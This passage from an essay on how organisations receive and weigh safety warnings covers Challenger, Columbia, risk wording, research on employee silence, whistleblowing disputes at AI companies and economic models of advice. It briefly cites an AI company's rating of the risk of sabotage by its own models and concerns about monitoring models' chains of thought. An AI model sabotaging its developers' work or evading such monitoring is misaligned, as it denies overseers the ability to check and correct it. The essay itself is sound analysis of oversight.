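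The two accounts conflict over the managers' motives and over who shared in the mistake. Vaughan argued that the managers were following NASA's rules and customs as they understood them, including the custom of demanding numbers from anyone with a technical objection, and did not knowingly gamble with lives. She also argued that the engineers had helped build the case for flying with damaged seals.

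Boisjoly's testimony partly supports her. One chart he presented that evening also listed the reasons for continuing to fly, and he called part of it his "comfort basis" for normal conditions. But he had not stopped worrying. He had warned Thiokol in an earlier memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that without immediate action "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". The witnesses disagreed about how unusual the evening was. Hardy said the discussion resembled many earlier ones, while Lund said Marshall had never challenged him like that before.

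Vaughan's account better explains why NASA was flying with eroding seals at all, while the simpler account, that managers ignored the experts, better explains why Thiokol's answer changed in half an hour without new test results. Giving experts a veto would help if the simpler account is right, but it might not if Vaughan is right, because the experts may already have approved each small step. In that case, somebody would also have to compare current practice with the original standard instead of with the last flight.

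### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA's photo analysts saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell whether it had caused damage. Columbia stayed in orbit for another two weeks and broke up during its return on 1 February, after hot gas entered the wing.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA and contractor staff asked three times for images of the wing, which the US military might have been able to take from the ground or from space. The photo analysts made the first request, and the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike, made the other two. Rodney Rocha, one of the team's leaders, wrote to his managers that without better pictures the team's answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable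 to horrible".

The military had started to prepare when Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, tried to find out who wanted the images. She asked several managers whether there was a "requirement" for them. None knew of one, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to The New York Times (2003), Ham later said she had spent much of the day asking who wanted the images and had learned nothing. The Board noted that she never asked the engineers who were analysing the strike.

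Those engineers took the cancellation as a refusal of their own request. They then heard that they could have images only if they showed a "mandatory need". When investigators asked what that meant, most of the engineers shrugged. They needed evidence that the wing was badly damaged to get the pictures they needed to check it. The Board wrote that, in effect, "NASA inverted this burden of proof."

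#### The slide

Without images, the engineers relied on Crater, a computer model that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Its developers had tested it on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The engineers estimated the foam at up to 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the size of the largest piece tested. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the engineers discounted this result because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces.

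They presented their work on 24 January. One slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", and only its last lines mentioned that the foam was far outside the range of the tests. Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting information, analysed the slide for the Board. He found that it used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a barely relevant test result to damage that would kill the crew. He suggested that the presenters should have used the title to say that the models were irrelevant.

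The briefing took 40 minutes and drew so many engineers that some had to stand in the hallway. An hour later, a manager named Don McCormack summarized it for Ham's team in about three minutes, without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the foam and where it had hit. In restating his conclusion, Ham said there was "no safety of flight" issue, and McCormack agreed. The official minutes did not mention the foam. The night before the briefing, a flight director had written to the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

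Columbia is a less clear case of engineers being ignored than Challenger, because the Debris Assessment Team itself concluded that its analysis showed no danger to the flight. The team stressed how uncertain this was, but most of that uncertainty was lost as the conclusion was passed up the hierarchy. Good news also reached more people than bad news did. Robert Daugherty, an engineer who simulated landings with damaged tyres, sent his favourable results to a wide group and the worst ones only to his own managers and a few colleagues.

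Missing pictures were only part of the problem. According to Spaceflight Now, the Board found that the information available during the flight was adequate to determine the foam's effect on the wing. A later NASA presentation used Newton's second law to estimate the force of the impact at thousands of pounds, enough to break the panel on the wing's leading edge. The engineers had concentrated on the tiles, partly because of a long-standing belief that foam could not damage the leading-edge panels. Better communication alone would not have corrected that belief, although clear images might have.

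The Board recommended giving control over technical requirements and waivers to an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

### Managers' odds and engineers' odds

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At that lower rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years before expecting to lose one.

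Feynman compared these figures with the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 out of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle's main engines produced a similar disagreement:

| Who estimated | Chance of failure from the main engines |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
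| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The engineers also disagreed among themselves, and those who worked for the manufacturer were far more optimistic than those at Marshall. But the Marshall engineers reported to the managers who used the lowest figure, so the estimated risk fell by a factor of more than 300 between the engineers and their own managers. The shuttle flew 135 times in all, with two losses, or about 1 in 68.

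The successful flights that managers pointed to were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. If the true chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99 to the 24th power, or about 79%. A run of that length therefore gives little reason to think the chance of loss was 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 100.

Feynman also objected to officials' claim that the O-rings had a "safety factor of three". They claimed this because gas had eroded the rings to only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. He wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for cracks. Thiokol's managers had used the same factor of three to justify the launch.

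AI companies also argue from past experience. In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic gives experience with earlier models as one reason to expect that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, has no dangerous goals. Such experience is reasonable evidence when the new model resembles the earlier ones. It becomes weaker as models grow more capable, and weaker still if the earlier models showed problems that staff have come to accept.

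### What "unlikely" means

Most warnings express risk in words, and readers attach very different numbers to the same words. Sherman Kent, who helped run the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described the problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

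Kent proposed fixing a numerical range for each phrase, and some organisations now do so, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%. Such definitions only partly solve the problem. David Budescu and colleagues tested the panel's phrases on members of the public in 24 countries in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014). Readers put the probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they thought "very unlikely" events were more likely than the scientists meant. Adding numbers to the text brought readers' estimates closer to the intended ones.

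Numbers also help more when they appear beside the phrase they define. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues, in *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), gave 924 people statements that used the US intelligence agencies' official terms for probability. Without guidance, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. With the range in brackets beside the phrase, the figure rose to 66%, which still left a third of interpretations outside the range. A table that readers could open in another window did not help much.

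Different interpretations of the same warning can reverse a decision. Suppose that launching a model is worth $2 billion to a company, that the worst plausible harm would cost $100 billion, and that safety staff report a "low risk" of that harm. The launch breaks even at a 2% probability of harm, and "low" could mean more or less than that. One executive takes it to mean 1%, which gives an expected loss of $1 billion, and wants to launch. Another takes it to mean 5%, which gives an expected loss of $5 billion, and wants to wait. They may spend the meeting arguing about how much risk the company should accept when they disagree only about what the word means.

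#### "Low" and "cannot rule out" in AI companies' reports

The summary of Anthropic's February report uses phrases of this kind. It rates the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models as "very low but not negligible" and the risk that they help someone to create new chemical or biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A reader can guess which risk is higher but can't tell whether either is below 2%. Just after the table of ratings, Anthropic concludes that risks are "low for each of our priority threat models", without mentioning the substantial uncertainty. A careful reader can find it in the full report, which explains the reasoning at length, but an executive who reads only the conclusion will miss it.

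"Cannot rule out" is even harder to interpret, because it could describe a probability of 0.1% or 60%. During Columbia's flight, Ham asked whether NASA could say that foam was never dangerous. A colleague answered that it was "not possible to PRECLUDE a potential catastrophic event". This written answer was correct, but it did not revive the request for images. NASA's managers were waiting for someone to demonstrate a danger, whereas OpenAI used almost the same wording about Astra's cyber capabilities and the unresolved doubt led to a partial pause. Safety staff who write "we cannot rule out" should therefore add their estimate of the probability and what the company's rules require while the doubt remains.

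#### The case against false precision

Putting a number on every concern can mislead readers. If a specialist writes "0.7%" about an event that has never happened, readers may think somebody measured it. Once the figure is in a spreadsheet, people forget the assumptions behind it. NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000 misled people more than "we don't know" would have. Requiring a number for every concern can also silence people with good reasons to worry. Boisjoly was right about the cold, but he could not quantify the risk.

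But vague estimates also lose useful information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded more than 888,000 forecasts of political events to coarser categories, such as those in verbal scales. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Those forecasters were answering questions that soon had a known outcome, so they could learn from their mistakes. People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe get hardly any such feedback, so the second decimal place in their estimates is probably meaningless.

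Giving a range and the reason for it avoids both problems. Staff who write "Between 1% and 5%, by our judgement, mainly because we have not tested the model with the tools that attackers use" don't claim to know more than they do, and they help an executive decide whether to wait for more evidence. In the invented example, suppose that 1% and 5% are equally likely to be right. The average is 3%, so the expected loss is $3 billion and the company should not launch on current evidence. If a further test could show which figure is right, there would be an even chance of finding that the launch is worth $1 billion after allowing for the risk. The company could therefore justify spending up to $500 million on the test, including the cost of the delay.

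## Why employees raise concerns or stay silent

A well-worded risk estimate doesn't help an executive if the person who made it doesn't share it. Organisational psychologists call raising a concern with someone who could act on it "voice", and withholding it "silence". Their research, mostly in ordinary workplaces, suggests that people stay silent for several reasons, so a company that removes one may leave the others in place.

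### Reluctance to pass on bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found that people hesitate to deliver bad news even when they had no part in causing it. In their experiment, participants learned that another participant, Glen, should phone home about either good or bad news, and they were more willing to tell him which kind it was when it was good. Rosen and Tesser called this the "MUM effect", from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed the experiment to exclude other explanations, such as an obvious reward or punishment for the messenger. In a student summary, however, Vaswani (2014) reports that all but one of the participants gave Glen the message once he prompted them.

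A field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, found a similar reluctance among strangers. Researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. When the message was important, finders were more likely to return cards with good news than cards with bad news, except in Madrid. The finders had little to fear from a recipient they had never met, so fear of punishment is unlikely to explain the difference.

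Employees may stay silent partly out of concern for the person who would hear the bad news. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked 360 students to imagine they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam result, and analysed 309 of the answers. On a seven-point scale, average reluctance to tell the friend was 5.44 when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of being blamed did. However, the students only imagined the conversation, and employees may feel differently about giving bad news to a manager than to a close friend.

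### Silence towards managers

Hierarchy gives people more reasons to keep quiet. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time business courses or knew about the study through them. The participants worked in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four said they had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with a superior, and only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up.

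The employees could give more than one reason for their silence. Twelve feared a label such as "troublemaker", 11 feared damaging a relationship, 10 thought speaking up would make no difference, and nine feared retaliation such as losing their job or a promotion. These counts are too close for their order to mean much, but they show that formal punishment was only one worry among several. Someone who gets a reputation as difficult may lose colleagues' cooperation and then struggle to do the job, even if no manager has decided to punish them.

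Fifteen of the 40 people said they had avoided discussing the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, making it the most commonly avoided topic. This matters for safety work because a warning about a model often implies that someone else's safeguard or test is inadequate.

Silence can also spread. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that employees develop shared beliefs about whether speaking up is dangerous or pointless, partly by watching what happens to others. They did not test this theory on a new sample. The later interviews fit it fairly well, since 26 of the 34 people who had stayed silent thought that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. As a result, a manager may hear nothing about a problem that everyone below them knows about.

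Teams within one company can differ a good deal in how safe their members feel speaking up. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that a team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members of such a team expect to be able to admit a mistake or ask an awkward question without the team humiliating or punishing them. Teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, such as discussing errors and asking for feedback, and this behaviour was associated with better performance. Psychological safety is different from getting along well, since members of a close team may avoid disagreement because they like one another.

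A good manager may still inherit silence from elsewhere. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies of the unspoken rules people follow when deciding whether to speak to a superior. They began with interviews at a large corporation, used a survey to see whether other workers held the same beliefs, and then developed and tested survey measures of five of them:

- The boss will take criticism of a project personally.
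- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms your career.

These beliefs helped explain employees' silence even after accounting for other known factors. People may follow them without feeling afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the study: "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place."

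The second rule is a particular problem for safety staff, who often have to warn about something before they can prove it. An engineer who accepted that rule might never have raised Boisjoly's concern about the O-rings. The rule against going over the boss's head also discourages people from using a dissent channel, a formal procedure for sending a disagreement past their own manager, even if the company has one.

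### Fear and futility

An employee may stay silent because they expect punishment or because they expect the warning to change nothing. Suppose that speaking up has a probability q of changing a decision and a probability r of bringing punishment. Let V be how much the employee values changing the decision, and C what the punishment would cost them. Ignoring everything else, they have reason to speak when

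q × V > r × C.

An engineer with $2 million in company equity might see a 2% chance of losing it by objecting to a release, an expected loss of $40,000. If the objection has a 1% chance of changing the decision, speaking up is worthwhile only if the engineer values that change at more than $4 million. Halving the chance of punishment would lower that figure to $2 million. Raising the chance of success to 10% instead would lower it to $400,000. If the objection had no chance of success, the engineer would have no reason to speak, even with complete protection from retaliation.

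Milliken and colleagues compare choosing whether to speak up to calculating the expected harms and benefits. But they point out that fear can distort this calculation, because a frightened person more easily remembers evidence that confirms the fear and may then overestimate the danger.

Using a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) and new surveys, Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan found in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (2021) that voice and silence are not simply opposites, since someone can raise five concerns and hold back a sixth. How much people spoke up depended more on whether they thought they had influence, while how much they held back depended more on psychological safety. Protection from retaliation may therefore reduce the number of concerns staff hide without doing as much to make them raise new ones.

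Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that employees who feel powerless are also more likely to stay silent, as NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* (2014) describes. They ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* reports that the effect was much weaker when employees saw their supervisor as open to input. Feeling powerless can involve both fear and futility, so we can't tell from these results which of the two an open supervisor reduces.

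Nobody at Thiokol spoke when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, perhaps partly because Boisjoly and Thompson had already tried and objecting again seemed futile. Asking for objections works better before people decide that objecting is pointless.

### How well this evidence applies to AI companies

Much of this research relies on self-reports, and people may misremember why they kept quiet or give a reason that makes them look better. Most of it is also correlational, so psychological safety may lead people to speak up, or people may come to feel safe after speaking up without trouble. In the meta-analysis *Psychological Safety* (2017), M. Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and found that psychological safety is associated with more information sharing and learning. The large sample makes the association hard to dismiss, but combining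 correlational studies can't show which causes which.

Safety staff at frontier AI companies have the job of finding problems, so raising one should seem less out of place for them than for an accountant or a sales trader. Some have been blunt in public. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes posts that two OpenAI researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, wrote before the company dismissed them. Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that the company allowed him to say so.

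Employees with large equity holdings have more to lose than most workers, and much of what they know is confidential. An employee worried about a secret training method can't easily ask a friend at another company whether the concern is justified.

There is little survey evidence on AI company staff. The closest substitute is Pacing the Frontier, a 2026 petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, another of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that she had signed it with 1,385 others and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. According to the three researchers, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. This shows that hundreds of people there were willing to criticize the industry's pace by signing, but not how many of the others disagreed with the petition and how many were afraid to sign it.

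### Equity, exit terms and the "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Employees who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and the agreement barred signatories from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that spring, said he had given up equity to remain free to criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

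After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. The terms applied to departing employees but could also have affected those who stayed. An employee has more influence in an internal argument if everyone knows they could resign and explain why in public. Making that option expensive weakens their position, even if they never intend to use it.

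After OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, an outside investigation looked into what had happened. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that employees had no confidential way to share information with the investigators. Altman was already back in charge, so any employee who shared damaging information would have risked him finding out.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Several signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation," they wrote, in a passage quoted by The Verge Today. They asked companies to:

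- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from retaliating against employees who go public after other routes have failed

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year, and California has since passed a law that protects some AI company staff who report catastrophic risks. These changes mainly address formal retaliation. They do much less to help a specialist who fears becoming known for slowing launches, or who thinks the launch will go ahead anyway.

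### The dismissal of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Wang, Korbak and Balesni, who all worked on safety and alignment. Wang had helped lead its safety case programme. Korbak was its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni was trying to persuade AI companies to keep their models' chains of thought readable. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and safety staff read it for signs of misbehaviour.

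Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* investigation, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, was helping METR with the Hugging Face investigation. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

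The researchers say they received nothing in writing that explained what they had mishandled. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, with no details | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details first and kept his managers informed |
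| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting; she had asked for its removal, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the SAG and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking the Astra story and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They said the company wrote its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. They also mentioned rumours about a leaked board-level memo and said nobody had ever raised the matter with them.

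The letter contains three recommendations. OpenAI should keep Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. It should preserve its ability to monitor frontier models. And it should protect open discussion with outside safety researchers, with clear rules on how employees may work with them.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces in full. They said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had also uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", which they did not describe. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. According to Mowshowitz, a staff memo said OpenAI "strongly agreed" with the letter's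 recommendations.

OpenAI and the three researchers agree that the company fired them after investigating how they handled information, and that the researchers had argued for safety measures inside the company. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule, whether the rules were clear, and why OpenAI fired them. Korbak believes he lost his job for warning that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its models, according to a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni thinks the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

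The public evidence can't settle these disagreements, though OpenAI may have good legal reasons for withholding details. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with a genuine leak inquiry, since the people who talk most with outside safety groups are natural suspects when information reaches outsiders. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, but they also prevent an employer from checking what someone shared. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had not approved Signal for this use, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, which makes the reason Wang reports harder to understand.

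#### Did the firings frighten colleagues?

The researchers wrote in their letter that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". Korbak later said colleagues had told them they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This evidence is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute. Mowshowitz observed that people still at OpenAI had not commented, which could mean that they were afraid, agreed with the company or didn't want to discuss colleagues in public.

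Still, the claim is plausible whichever side is right about the firings. The research on silence suggests that employees learn what is safe partly by watching what happens to others. If the three did commit a serious breach, colleagues who don't know what it was can't tell how close their own behaviour is to it, so they may stop doing things OpenAI would have been happy for them to do. In the earlier example, if the dismissals raised the engineer's estimate of the chance of punishment from 2% to 5%, the engineer would need to value changing the decision at more than $10 million instead of $4 million.

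OpenAI had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on alignment, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the leak was a pretext and that the company had really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. Employees who believe him have another reason to doubt OpenAI's explanation of the 2026 dismissals.

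On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. Their letter (described in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*) cites a *New York Times* report that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, those employees were willing to speak up, and a promise of protection would not have fixed the monitoring problem.

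Clearer rules would help with the fear the researchers described. Anthropic's October agreement with METR tells employees to share information with METR's staff except in listed categories, such as model architectures, and employees can check that list before a conversation. OpenAI announced its own outside assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research, but with tighter limits on contact with staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the company must be involved before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The rule is clear, but it prevents these employees from raising a concern through Apollo without the company knowing.

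## How decision-makers weigh the advice they hear

An executive who receives a warning has to decide how much to believe it. Economists study this problem with mathematical models in which advisers and decision-makers want somewhat different things. Psychologists mostly study it in experiments where people make a guess, hear someone else's, and may then change their own.

### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard economic model of advice. Economists call it a "cheap talk" model because the adviser gives up nothing by sending a message and the listener can't check it.

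Suppose an adviser knows how risky an AI system is. The risk, m, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The adviser sends a message, and the decision-maker then picks a response, y, where 0 means releasing the system without restrictions and 1 means withholding it. The decision-maker wants the response to match the risk and suffers a loss of (y − m)² when it doesn't. The adviser wants the response to be higher than the risk by b, the bias, and suffers a loss of (y − m − b)². Both know b.

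Exact reports can't stay credible when an adviser wants a stronger response than the decision-maker does. With a gap of b = 0.1, an adviser who sees a risk of 0.4 wants a response of 0.5, and will report 0.5 if the decision-maker takes reports at face value. A decision-maker who expects this will subtract 0.1, so the adviser will add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that a decision-maker can believe only rough messages, each covering a range of risks.

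With two messages, "low" and "high", let x be the risk at which the adviser switches from one to the other. A decision-maker who hears "low" knows only that the risk is between 0 and x, and responds with the midpoint, x/2. "High" gets the response (1 + x)/2. At the switching point the adviser must be indifferent between the two, so the adviser's ideal response, x + b, has to lie halfway between them:

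x + b = (2x + 1)/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

For b = 0.1, the split is at 0.3, and the two responses are 0.15 and 0.65. An adviser who sees a risk of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both of those.

More messages are possible when the bias is smaller. Each range has to be longer than the one below it by 4b, or the adviser would be tempted to exaggerate. If there are N ranges, those extra lengths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, and they must fit between 0 and 1 with some room left for the lowest range. The largest number of believable messages is therefore the largest N for which

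2N(N − 1)b < 1.

When the adviser's bias (b) is 0.1, two messages give 0.4, which is below the limit of 1, but three give 1.2, so the adviser can credibly use at most two. A bias of 0.01 allows seven. At a bias of 0.25, two messages give exactly 1, which is not below the limit, so nothing the adviser says is credible and the decision-maker responds with 0.5 every time.

This is roughly what happens to a specialist whom executives think of as always cautious. With b = 0.1, the executive responds to "high" with 0.65 whether the risk is 0.35 or 0.95, and the adviser can't signal that this time is different because they would also have said "high" about a moderate risk. "Low" is more informative because it puts the risk below 0.3, so an executive can learn more from a cautious specialist who clears a release than from one who objects.

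The temptation to exaggerate hurts the adviser too. If the adviser could commit to telling the truth, the response would always equal the risk, and the adviser's loss would be b², or 0.01. With two messages, the adviser's average loss is about 0.041, roughly four times as much.

b measures only how far apart the adviser's and executive's preferences are, not which of them is unreasonable. If a specialist counts harm to outsiders and the executive ignores it, b is positive because of what the executive leaves out. The executive's beliefs about b also matter, since even a specialist with no bias will have no influence if the executive is convinced that b is 0.25.

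### How an adviser can become believable

A warning carries more weight if the adviser loses something by giving it. Suppose b = 0.25, so messages that involve no such loss are worthless, but the adviser now loses an amount c by saying "high", in the same units as the other losses. By the same calculation as before, the split is at 1/2 − 2b + 2c. With c = 0.1 the split is at 0.2, and the decision-maker has a reason to listen again. In a company, the adviser might give up a weekend to write up the case, or lose some standing with colleagues.

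But the difficulty of objecting, which makes a warning credible, also discourages people from giving one. If this difficulty, c, rises to 0.35, the split between "low" and "high" moves to 0.7, so an adviser who sees a risk of 0.65 says "low". Executives at a company where objecting is very hard will hear only warnings about extreme risks.

Executives learn more from evidence they can check than from claims they can't. If an adviser can show or withhold test results but can't fake them, a cautious adviser with the most alarming results will show them. An executive who hears "high risk" without any results will then suspect something milder, which gives an adviser with slightly less alarming results a reason to show those, and so on down the scale. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom with starting this line of work in 1981. The paper studies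 an intermediate case, in which advisers can lie but suffer for it, for example through a bad conscience. More information gets through than when advisers can lie without consequence, but they still inflate their claims, and they send the same message for all of the highest risks, so the executive can't tell those risks apart.

Safety staff can often produce evidence that doesn't depend on the temperament of whoever made it, such as a recording of a model breaking into a test network. Temperament does affect their worries about what the model might do after six months of use, because nobody has those results yet.

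Advisers can also earn belief by clearing releases when they think the releases are safe. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. One specialist objects to 90% of the dangerous models and 80% of the safe ones, and another objects to 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. By Bayes' rule, an objection from the first raises the probability of danger from 10% to only 11%:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11.

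Suppose two safety specialists catch the same share of dangerous models, but the second objects to far fewer safe ones. An objection from the second raises the probability that a model is dangerous to 50%, while an objection from the first gives the executive little reason to stop. However, a specialist with the second's reputation may clear a doubtful release to save credibility for a worse one.

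### Yes-men

Advisers may also shade their reports towards what the executive already thinks. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how this can happen even in a firm that wants honest reports. The firm wants a worker to study a question carefully, but it can't observe the effort or objectively measure the result. The manager therefore compares the worker's findings with whatever information the manager has, and judges the worker by whether the two agree. This works well as long as the worker has no idea what the manager thinks. Because both are looking at the same facts, the worker's best chance of agreeing with the manager is then to study those facts and report them honestly.

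Once a worker has a hint of the manager's opinion, a reward for agreement encourages the worker to conform. Suppose a specialist's tests point to a 10% risk, but the chief executive has let slip a guess of about 2%. A specialist who wants to seem sound does best to report a figure in between, perhaps 5%. The chief executive then thinks that independent work has nearly confirmed the guess, when the guess itself influenced the figure. This can happen without any threats, and the specialist may not even notice making the adjustment.

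In Prendergast's model, larger rewards lead to more effort but also more conformity, so a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz dispute that trade-off in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that an optimally designed "integrity contract" can secure both effort and truth. If they are right, firms can reward people without creating yes-men, provided they design the rewards well. Either way, an executive can avoid much of the problem by hearing the specialist's estimate before giving their own opinion.

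Advisers may distort their choice of recommendation as well as their estimates. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, studied an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a superior who can also reject them all. The adviser broadly shares the superior's goals but ignores what the superior gains by rejecting everything. When rejection is moderately attractive, the adviser leans towards the project that is easiest to justify, even if another would be better for both of them. A security specialist might likewise recommend a familiar filter over an unfamiliar containment measure that would work better, because they expect the executive to reject the containment measure and do nothing.

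### Formal and real authority

An executive who can overrule advice may seldom know enough to do so sensibly. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Real authority depends on who has the information.

In their model a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. Let E be the chance that the superior learns enough to choose, and e the chance that the subordinate does. A superior who has learned enough takes the decision. If only the subordinate has, the superior does best to accept the recommendation, provided their interests are close enough, because choosing blindly could be disastrous. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

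(1 − E) × e.

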